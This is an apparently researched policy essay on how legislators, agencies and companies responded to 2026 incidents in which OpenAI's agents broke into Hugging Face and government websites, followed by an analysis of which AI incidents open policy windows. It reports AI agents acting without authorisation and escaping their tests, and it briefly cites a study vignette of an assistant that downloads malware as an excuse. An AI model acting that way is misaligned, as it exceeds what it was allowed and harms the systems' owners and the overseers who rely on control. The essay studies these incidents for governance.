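On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they divided it up. They introduced the part on the most advanced models, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. Crowell & Moring says the main House bill was introduced in June and WLRN says July, so the June date is that of the draft.

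The bill arrived two days after OpenAI's admission, and the Los Angeles Times column *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) discusses the two together. But the June draft already contained the main provisions, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Developers would have to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, and independent organisations would audit them under the Commerce Department's supervision. The sponsors changed the text before introducing it, and Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, thanked them for taking up suggestions on the draft. Those suggestions explain the changes at least as well as the break-in does.

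The table sets out the main proposals. A dash marks a bill whose text is not known to have changed.

| Proposal | First public version | Formal introduction | Change after the break-ins | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Draft of 4 June | 23 July | Trahan is rewriting it | She may advance it without Obernolte |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | 23 July | 23 July | – | Lieu plans to promote it in 2027 |
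| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Before September | Before September | – | Not passed |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | Thune and Klobuchar's bill of November 2023 | No new text introduced | Drafts with a duty of care and a power to block models | Stalled, but Cruz spoke in November of talks about 2027 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Announced 3 September | Later in September | – | Casar wants action in January |
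| Stop Rogue AI Act (Gottheimer and Lawler) | Announced 9 September | Not by mid-September | – | Still a proposal |

Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce all of these in January.

The AI Kill Switch Act is easier to connect with the break-ins. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran unveiled it after the hack (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*). It would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. The idea was at least two years old, since California's vetoed SB 1047 had included a similar requirement. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had his own version, in which companies, rather than the government, would control the switch. The Wall Street Journal article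 reprinted by Hindustan Times reports that Trump had earlier spoken in favour of kill switches, so a bill like Kennedy's might avoid a veto.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban "superintelligence" and halt advanced AI development until the government had a dedicated safety agency. The bill defines superintelligence partly by the ability to gain unauthorised access to secured systems, which OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated at Hugging Face. The announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, so his warning did not prompt it. Sanders had already asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in August to pause development, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*. The Stop Rogue AI Act is much narrower and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)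 to write standards for tracking and controlling agents.

Some members of Congress preferred to let victims sue. Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed to make the operators and developers of agents liable for hacking, and Trahan proposed a similar right to sue in a separate House bill. On 21 July, the day of OpenAI's admission, Mark Warner introduced his bill on testing models before release (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but he had almost certainly written it before he knew who had broken into Hugging Face.

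A few senators tried to bypass the committees in September. Everett and Gold reported that Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill quickly unless a member objects. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also asked for a vote on their bill. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

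### Why the Senate talks stalled

John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023. Their negotiations had the best chance of producing a law, because Thune controlled the Senate's schedule and Cruz chaired the committee responsible for the bill.

By mid-September their drafts contained a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against catastrophic harm. The drafts would let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was complying and send government auditors to test its products, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them that the parties had not agreed on a bill and that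 his committee could not take one up before the election.

State pre-emption was an obvious difficulty, because the part of the draft on blocking models would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Cruz had tried in 2025 to bar states from regulating AI at all, but the Senate rejected his moratorium almost unanimously (Fox News, *State-level AI rules survive — for now — as Senate sinks moratorium*). Two Republicans, Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, were among its opponents. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and governors of both parties objected, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

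The House sponsors had met the same resistance. Their June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, but not those on how people use them. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the president of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, said she would applaud serious regulation but opposed any limit on the states. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Many people who might have supported federal rules did not think them worth giving up state rules for.

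In November Trahan was working on a compromise version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, Lau and colleagues report. If Congress required one audit a year and California required two, a company would need one under the June approach and two under Trahan's. Obernolte, who wanted uniform national rules, had not agreed to the change. The oil spill bills had stalled over the same question for fourteen years, until House negotiators gave up pre-emption in 1990.

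The immediate obstacle in the Senate, though, may have been a fight over who would run the safety tests, rather than pre-emption. Stan (2026) describes the fight in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, whereas the House bill relied on private auditors. The choice matters because government testers need enough skilled staff to examine every new model, and private auditors depend on the companies for business.

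Congress had little time to settle either dispute. Cruz had cancelled a committee vote planned for before the August recess because he wanted to concentrate on child safety. After the standstill in September, the only remaining chance was the lame-duck session between the election and January. Kennedy thought a broad AI bill was probably impossible even then.

Trump had suggested in mid-September that he would not sign new rules for AI, which made compromise in Congress less attractive. A Republican who gave up pre-emption, or a Democrat who accepted it, would anger allies for the sake of a bill that might never become law. His opposition was probably a greater problem than the shortage of time, since Congress can pass a bill quickly when its leaders want it, as it did with the COVID-19 laws of 2020.

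### The accord of 29 September

On the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The companies promised to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent outside auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

The accord is voluntary, although AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it does not rule out later regulation. Trump called it "morally binding", but no agency can fine a company for ignoring it and no court can order one to comply. A dishonest or careless auditor would lose at most its reputation, whereas under the FRONTIER Act the government could revoke the auditor's licence.

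The government has some indirect means of enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a developer that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a case. The administration also has considerable power over individual companies, as when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them around the end of June. But officials would be using such powers for a purpose other than the one Congress granted them for, and they could spare a favoured company.

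INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate, worked alongside a regulator that could close plants, but the AI companies that signed the accord face no comparable regulator. Cooperating may also get companies into legal trouble. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

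### What federal agencies did

The Trump administration had chosen voluntary measures before the break-ins. *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and Frame, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. On 2 June, Trump issued an order on frontier AI and national security, and by 1 July officials were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies. On 14 July, two days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the White House unveiled Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse required by the June order for software weaknesses that AI models discover.

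Even an independent regulator was under discussion before OpenAI's admission. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the administration might create one modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. Hugging Face had made its announcement only a day earlier, so officials had almost certainly begun work on the plan before then.

The federal measure that most clearly followed the break-ins was a list of ten voluntary practices for developers. NIST, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published it on 16 October, less than three months after OpenAI's admission. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the list covers incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. It urges developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to put monitoring systems where agents cannot reach them. Both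 recommendations address what had gone wrong that summer.

In October, the FTC used its legal powers to demand documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents and the companies' safeguards. It later sought testimony from Anthropic executives. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the break-ins expanded an existing inquiry.

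In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's usual term for AI. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about early February 2027. The force resembles the Kemeny Commission in its timing, but Clayton and his three deputies, who include the chairman of the FTC, are all serving officials. Carter chose the commission's members from outside the government, and they could criticise the regulator more freely.

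### State laws that were already moving

Illinois signed an AI audit law on 6 July, five days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face, so the law can't have been a response to that break-in.

On 9 September, the day after Coxon's resignation, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The resignation cannot explain why the bills passed, because California's legislature finishes its regular work at the end of August. The July break-in probably did not prompt them either, since members normally have to introduce bills by February. Legislators can still rewrite a bill during the summer, so the incidents may have influenced a few clauses.

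The break-ins could also have affected Newsom's decision. He had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 after heavy opposition, and vetoing an audit bill would have looked much worse in September 2026 than in June. But these bills required less of developers than SB 1047 had, and the idea of outside audits had by then also reached Illinois and the House draft, so he might well have signed them even if the break-ins had not happened.

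Most of California's other technology laws that month dealt with different problems. SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires companion chatbots to have crisis procedures and parental controls, and their operators to undergo outside child safety audits. It is a stricter successor to the 2025 chatbot law, and its name appears to refer to Adam Raine. Newsom also signed seven bills on data centres' use of water, electricity and land, and one that bars employers from letting AI alone decide whether to discipline or dismiss workers. A count of AI laws passed after the break-ins would include all of these and greatly exaggerate the break-ins' effect.

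Florida acted more directly, asking for an order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety measures. A state can try this while legislators are still negotiating because it doesn't need a new statute, but the outcome depends on whether existing law covers the developer's conduct.

### Training pauses and new commitments

OpenAI took the most expensive steps. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Axios. On 25 September, after disclosing that its agents had reached US government websites, it paused training of its most capable models. It can resume that training without anyone's permission. On 28 September it said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

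The September pause came more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack alone did not cause it. By then, more incidents had occurred, Dario Amodei had called for a slowdown, and the New York Times was about to report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of tests. OpenAI may have acted out of concern about its models, its reputation or new regulation, and the timing is consistent with all three.

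Amodei had also promised to give outside evaluators continuing access inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis made no such promise. METR's August investigation at OpenAI was short and narrow, a weakness that continuing access would address. The value of such access depends on what the evaluators may see and publish.

The break-in persuaded some legislators to control advanced AI, but other companies used it to support policies they already favoured, including making such AI widely available. On 27 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Hugging Face and others launched an alliance to build open security tools. They pointed out that defenders at Hugging Face had contained OpenAI's agents with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That month more than 20 companies, including several in the alliance, separately urged the administration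 not to restrict open-weight models.

Anthropic drafted its own federal bill and showed it to a few congressional offices in October. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the most advanced models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Commerce could ask a court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The July break-in fell far below these thresholds. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order without first going to court.

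Safety campaigners criticised Anthropic's draft for this reason, and because it would override some state laws, including California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the section on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. The episode suggests that a company's general support for regulation is a weak predictor of which rules it will accept.

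### Money and staff

Public spending on AI safety was small before the break-ins. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the spending package Congress was completing that month allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. In June, the sponsors of the Great American AI Act proposed authorising ten times as much, $100 million a year for three years, but an authorisation supplies no money until Congress passes an appropriation. The House Science Committee approved eleven bills from the package in July, but the full House had voted on none of them by mid-September.

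CAISI's director left in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. CAISI still had no statute of its own, and the House bills that would give it one were waiting for a vote. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, by contrast, was already an established regulator when it expanded after Three Mile Island.

Much larger sums went to using AI than to controlling it. By July federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research. Its 278 projects include work on medicine, electricity grids and quantum computing, so the money shouldn't be counted as a response to the break-ins.

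Both supporters and opponents of the AI industry put more money into political campaigns. In early December a new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign to halt advanced AI development, costing at least $1 million and modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. The industry's supporters had organised earlier and had more to spend. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan* reports that one political fund, Leading the Future, had $100 million and spent over $8 million in the summer to defeat the author of New York's AI safety law in a primary. In the week of the calls for a slowdown, a prominent technology investor started a separate effort to improve relations between the industry and Democrats.

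These sums leave out foundation grants, the companies' own safety budgets and applications to research training programmes. Foundations and companies can move money faster than Congress, so their spending would be a better early measure of a surge in effort than appropriations.

### Responses outside the United States

Twenty governments and the EU adopted *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* in September (Buza and Yönt Gökcen 2026, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*). As the title suggests, it is an appeal, whereas governments adopted two treaties after Chernobyl. The EU needed a new law less than the United States did, because the AI Act's rules for the most capable models were already in force.

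For September, Buza and Yönt Gökcen highlight the British government's announcement of legislation to make apps and devices block nude images for children. The proposal continues the pattern of narrow laws after the deepfake scandals. Australia had a more direct complaint because OpenAI's agents had got into government websites there, and the company disclosed another such case on 2 October.

The United States and China also began to discuss AI incidents. Chris Van Hollen had called for a dialogue with China on 9 September, before a planned meeting between the two governments. On 25 September, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Axios. An agreement to talk takes little effort and does not require either country to change how its companies train models. Such light obligations were also part of the appeal of the 1986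 convention on early notification.

### Plans for January 2027

The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that lawmakers have promised. The latest promises, from the end of November, concern Google's dealings with schools, the Nvidia scandal and companies that supply surveillance technology to the government. Any inquiry into the break-ins will therefore have to compete with these for committee time and staff.

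Legislative plans vary widely. Trahan's revised bill would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Coxon had warned about self-improving AI, so this addition may owe more to him than to the attack on Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Casar and Representative Yassamin Ansari want to begin with a pause and a ban on superintelligence. Trump has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", so he is very unlikely to sign such a bill.

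A smaller agreement seems possible. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risks. AP lists mandatory incident reports and independent evaluation among the leading proposals, although legislators had still not agreed on pre-emption. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats might match their bills to the White House's March legislative framework. But that framework covers children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, so a bill based on it could pass without doing much about agents that escape from tests.

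Democrats were also arguing about which committee should handle AI. House Democrats had considered a select committee on AI since September. In the Senate, John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed one in letters to both candidates for party leader, Chuck Schumer and Van Hollen, and withheld his endorsement while he waited for a plan, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden, who was due to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to know what a new committee would cover, and Sanders did not commit himself. Cruz said that taking the subject away from his committee and others "makes no sense".

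Supporters of a select committee can cite the Great American AI Act, which its sponsors had to break up because it fell under as many as eight committees. A single committee could write a broad bill and settle disputes over it before it reached the floor. But the existing committees have drafts and experienced staff, while a new one would need months to hire people and agree on its powers. Past working groups on AI, including the one Schumer set up in 2023, also produced more reports than laws.

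House Democrats had convened a smaller body, a five-member commission, in December 2025, seven months before the break-ins. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said it was meant to prepare a framework for Congress. Its members include Lieu and Josh Gottheimer, sponsors of the kill-switch bill and the Stop Rogue AI Act. Critics object that its members have received unusually large campaign contributions from the industry, which may help its proposals pass but make campaigners less likely to trust them.

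Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer on 1 December. His office had promised to work with the incoming committee chairs on a comprehensive bill, but he had not said whether he wanted a new committee. Three days later, AP reported that senators had still not decided.

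## What kind of AI incident could open a policy window

By December 2026 the agent break-ins had led to no federal AI safety law, while fake nude pictures of schoolgirls had led to a federal law in 19 months. Seven features of an event might explain such differences: whether it is sudden, whether people can see the harm, whether the victims are identifiable, whether the cause is clear, whether there is somebody to blame, whether the harm crosses borders, and whether similar events follow.

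The table rates nine cases on these features. "Repeated" means similar events made the news within about two years, and a dash means there was too little harm to rate. Several ratings are debatable.

| Case | Sudden | Visible harm | Identifiable victims | Clear cause | Someone to blame | Harm across borders | Repeated | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide, in the US | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Statute after 87 days |
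| Three Mile Island | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Agency rules, industry inspectors |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Two treaties in five months |
| Exxon Valdez | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Statute after 512 days |
| Deepwater Horizon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No safety statute |
| ChatGPT's release | Yes | No | No | – | – | – | Yes | Stronger EU rules, new institutes |
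| School deepfakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Statute after 19 months |
| Deaths of chatbot users | Partly | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | California statute after a year |
| Agent break-ins | Yes | Little | Few | Yes | Yes | Little | Yes | No federal safety law by December |

Visible harm has the best record. Five of the six cases with visible harm led to a new safety law or treaty, and Deepwater Horizon was the exception. Of the three cases with little or no harm, only ChatGPT's release did much for legislation, and the EU already had a bill under way. But nine cases are very few. There are 84 ways to spread six laws over nine cases, and in 19 of them at least five laws land on the six harmful cases:

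19 / 84 ≈ 0.23

Chance alone could therefore easily produce this pattern.

We also can't separate the effect of visible harm from that of identifiable victims, because every case with one had the other. Chernobyl differed from Three Mile Island in both, and its harm also crossed borders. Nearly all the events were sudden, so we can learn little from them about whether suddenness matters. It is somewhat clearer that having a culprit is not enough, since everybody knew who ran the reactor at Three Mile Island and whose agents had broken into Hugging Face.

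The two oil spills' ratings differ only in repetition, but comparing them doesn't isolate its effect, because Congress also had more time and fewer disputes left to settle in 1989. The Exxon Valdez and the school deepfakes have identical ratings, yet the spill led to a broad law on liability and ship design and the deepfakes to a narrow law on images. An event's features evidently don't determine how much a law will cover.

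### Experiments on legislators and voters

Experiments can vary one thing at a time, although they measure clicks and opinions instead of laws. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 offices of US state legislators, randomly assigning each office one of six emails. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. The emails also stressed either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked the links and who signed up for or attended a webinar.

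Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control emails, and stories raised it by 34 percent. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 3 percent of offices had responded to the control emails, a 34 percent increase would have brought that to only about 4 percent.

One of the stories in Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another was about growing competition between the United States and China. Legislators of both parties engaged with the ethical emails about as much as with the economic ones, so a story about an identifiable victim did not evidently draw more interest than one about a foreign rival. The experiment took place in late 2021, before ChatGPT, and offices in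 states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond. Legislators who now receive AI stories every week may be harder to interest.

Getting a legislator's attention is also different from getting their support. *When Tried and True Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (2021) tested messages on state legislators and found that stories could reduce their support for public investment in childcare.

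The closest thing to a test of the July break-in comes from focus groups. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which conservative and liberal men and women used dials to rate messages about AI risk as they heard them. In late July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the break-in and saw a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the break-in before.

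Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and it reports no scores. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction, so the break-in may explain only part of the improvement. The weak effect of the executives' warnings is consistent with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which found little strong evidence that prominent warnings of catastrophe since ChatGPT's release had increased public interest in regulating AI.

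A story about one company's AI may change people's opinions of other companies' AIs. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. Readers of that version thought worse of the assistant and of chatbot or human assistants in general, depending on which they had read about. In a second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant with a name and gave their opinions of AIs or humans in general. The misconduct still lowered opinions of AIs but no longer affected opinions of humans.

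The result from Manoli and colleagues suggests that AI companies share a reputation much as the nuclear utilities did, whether or not they inspect one another. However, the researchers used an invented workplace story and did not ask about regulation.

Support for regulation was already high before the break-ins. In May 2026, 77 percent of registered voters called federal action on AI extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which 55 to 77 percent of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An incident can therefore raise general support for regulation only slightly, but it can do more to change how much voters care about the subject and which danger they have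 in mind. Engagious found in July that participants supported its six proposed policies, such as incident reporting and a mandatory kill switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

### The dispute over warning shots

Some advocates of AI safety hope that a warning shot will persuade governments in time. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks this hope is callous and mistaken. She argues that an event persuades only people who already understand the danger well enough to see what the event means.

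To illustrate this, she imagines an AI that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients because it has decided this will minimise costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest or doesn't believe them. Some people may argue about whether the patients should have been on life support at all.

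A commenter on her essay quoted a related objection by the writer Gwern, who was responding to threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, had made to users in 2023. Gwern pointed out that nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so one person can call it a warning and another can call it a bug that engineers have since patched. People who say they will worry once they see a warning shot haven't said what evidence would convince them.

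A warning shot is usually defined as an incident that "shows" a larger danger. Gwern's point is a problem for this definition, because sceptics will deny that the incident showed anything. Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event avoids a similar circularity. A comparable definition for AI would describe what a system did, such as entering computers without permission, and leave open whether anybody took this as a warning.

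Other commenters replied that policy windows are real even if "warning shot" is a poor name for them. One suggested that advocates should keep proposals ready, build relationships and avoid risking their credibility on minor incidents. Elmore agreed with all of this, so they disagree mostly about emphasis. She thinks events help in proportion to the persuading that advocates have already done. Another commenter valued accidents mainly as evidence for engineers, who can study a real failure in detail as air crash investigators do. Engineers studied the wrecked reactor at Three Mile Island for years.

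The reaction to the July break-in supports Gwern's view. OpenAI and ten House members used the words "warning shot", while President Trump called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a hoax. The focus groups fit Elmore's view less well, because people who had never heard of the break-in were horrified after a short explanation. But many of them compared it to films such as *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so popular culture may already have given them the kind of understanding that Elmore thinks people need.

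Two online essays expect more from governments. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* predicts this if a laboratory causes a major disaster. One reader credited it with noticing that sceptics often cite natural disasters, although a man-made accident may be more likely to lead to regulation. Another thought its title was too confident. *Warning shots* argues that politicians may act before any disaster, because a single AI incident could kill them too, whereas they could usually wait safely for other kinds of disaster to happen before acting. The argument assumes that politicians believe the danger is real, but Trump said in September that he did not.

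### Slow change and routine harm

AI may also become dangerous without any clear signal. Developers release slightly better models every few weeks, and people get used to each one. In experiments on climate change by Rachit Dubey and others, people found a record of whether a lake had frozen each winter more alarming than a graph of gradually rising temperatures. A measure that changes from no to yes, such as whether an AI can copy itself to another computer unaided, might therefore get more attention than a rising test score.

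Repeated harm can become normal too. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from the study of epidemics to describe how a type of AI incident develops. It may be rare at first and then spread faster than the technology. If nobody controls it, it settles at a high rate and becomes routine. The paper applies this to 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles between 2014 and 2025, and describes the bursts of press coverage after deaths as short-lived. Deepfakes showed a lasting shift to a higher level instead of separate peaks.

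Abraham and colleagues relied on incidents reported in the media, so a harm could appear to become rarer when journalists had only lost interest in it. Law-making can also continue after a harm becomes routine. Deepfakes kept producing new victims, and governments were still passing laws about them in 2026. Repeated incidents seem to help advocates most when they occur while a legislature is already considering a bill, as happened after the Exxon Valdez spill.

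### Conditions for an international agreement

Ben Norman, who writes about AI governance, compared cases including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, and identified five conditions that help warning shots lead to international agreements. The table shows how they apply to Chernobyl and to the break-ins of 2026.

| Norman's condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Agent break-ins, 2026 |
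|---|---|---|
| An institution that can convene governments and draft treaties | The International Atomic Energy Agency | No equivalent body for AI |
| Clear attribution | Neighbours traced the fallout to the Soviet Union | OpenAI admitted its part after ten days |
| Harm across borders | Contaminated food in much of Europe | Intrusions in more than one country, with little damage |
| Aligned political interests | A new Soviet policy of openness | Open disagreement over slowing down |
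| Available solutions | Guidelines on notification and assistance | Mostly proposals for national laws |

The ozone hole is Norman's best example of all five together. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, but industry resisted regulation for a decade. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The United Nations Environment Programme had already prepared a negotiating framework, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. COVID-19 did far more visible harm, but governments disputed its origin and put their own populations first. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

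Norman drew up his list from these cases, so the fact that they fit it isn't independent evidence. The 2026 break-ins are a better test, and the outcome was what he would expect. Twenty governments and the EU adopted an appeal, and the United States and China set up a channel for discussing incidents, but nobody adopted a binding treaty. Political interests differed widely. Chinese officials described Amodei's proposed slowdown as an American effort to contain their country, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026). American voters had split 51 to 49 in May on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, Fox News reported.

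Because four of the five conditions were weak or missing, the outcome doesn't show which one mattered most. Clear attribution was evidently not enough. The US-China channel suggests that governments can make a very light agreement under much worse conditions than Norman's list implies.

Chatham House claims that only a significant disruption is likely to break the deadlock over global AI governance. It expects lasting results mainly from crises that are hard to deny, harm all the major powers equally, and occur in fields where experts already have authority and governments already cooperate. The financial crisis of 2007–08 met these conditions. Banks failed in all the major economies at once, the causes were well understood, and central banks could act quickly. Governments later agreed on stricter bank capital rules and created the Financial Stability Board to monitor the financial system.

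WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers and demanded ransom in May 2017, is a closer precedent for the break-ins. It infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reformed its response to cyberattacks afterward, but very little international governance followed. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

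The 2026 break-ins met few of Chatham House's conditions. American companies had caused them, the harm was slight and uneven, and the US president rejected the broader warning. But cybersecurity had established experts, and within three months federal agencies issued practices for containing agents. That supports the idea that governments act fastest in fields where they already have expertise.

The condition that a crisis be undeniable is harder to use for forecasting, because it is usually clear only afterwards whether people will deny an event, which is the problem Gwern identified with warning shots. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and governments still argued about where it came from and whom to believe.

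### Six kinds of AI event

An alarming test result has no victims, so the nearest precedents are near misses and scientific measurements. After the 1977 near miss at the Davis-Besse reactor, an engineer wrote a memorandum urging clearer instructions, but he could not get even his own company to issue them. The ozone hole shows that a measurement can lead to a treaty, but only when many other conditions are also met. An alarming test result could prompt action by a developer or regulator that already has rules for responding to one. It is unlikely to open a legislative window by itself, because legislators would have to trust a technical judgement about harm that has not happened. This is one of the safer predictions here.

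An insider's resignation can turn a technical danger into a story about a person. Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic resembles the *Washington Post* story about Frances Kelsey, although Kelsey had stopped a drug whose victims were already known. Both stories had recent evidence behind them, the birth defects in Europe for Kelsey and the break-ins for Coxon. Another resignation could open a short problem window if it followed a documented incident, but confidence in this should be low because Coxon's is the only clear AI case and it coincided with Congress's return from recess. A resignation without such evidence would probably have much less effect, since earlier warnings seem to have done little to raise public interest in regulation.

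The obvious precedent for a capability release is ChatGPT, which opened a long period of attention but led to binding rules mainly where a bill was already under way. Another release could do the same if it gave officials a new experience, but a slightly better chatbot would not. A real surprise would likely draw attention, but what governments would do with that attention is hard to predict. After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, Congress spent far more on education and research. A Chinese model that clearly surpassed American ones might likewise lead to a faster race rather than to safety rules.

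An incident in which an AI agent acts without authority but does little damage most resembles Three Mile Island. In both cases, experts saw a larger danger than the visible harm suggested, and companies and agencies changed more than legislators did. A similar incident in 2027 would probably again lead first to investigations, voluntary commitments and technical guidance. It might move Congress more than the July break-in did, because Democrats will control the committees and could use it to support bills they already want. Or people may have come to see such incidents as normal, and Congress might respond less. The prediction about companies is more certain than either guess about Congress.

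A deadly misuse attack, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, would have visible harm, identifiable victims and somebody to blame. None of the nine cases matches this well. The September 11 attacks are closer, and Chatham House credits them with broad changes in financial monitoring, security cooperation and the use of international law. Many Americans already fear this kind of event. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but people were much more worried about others using AI to do harm.

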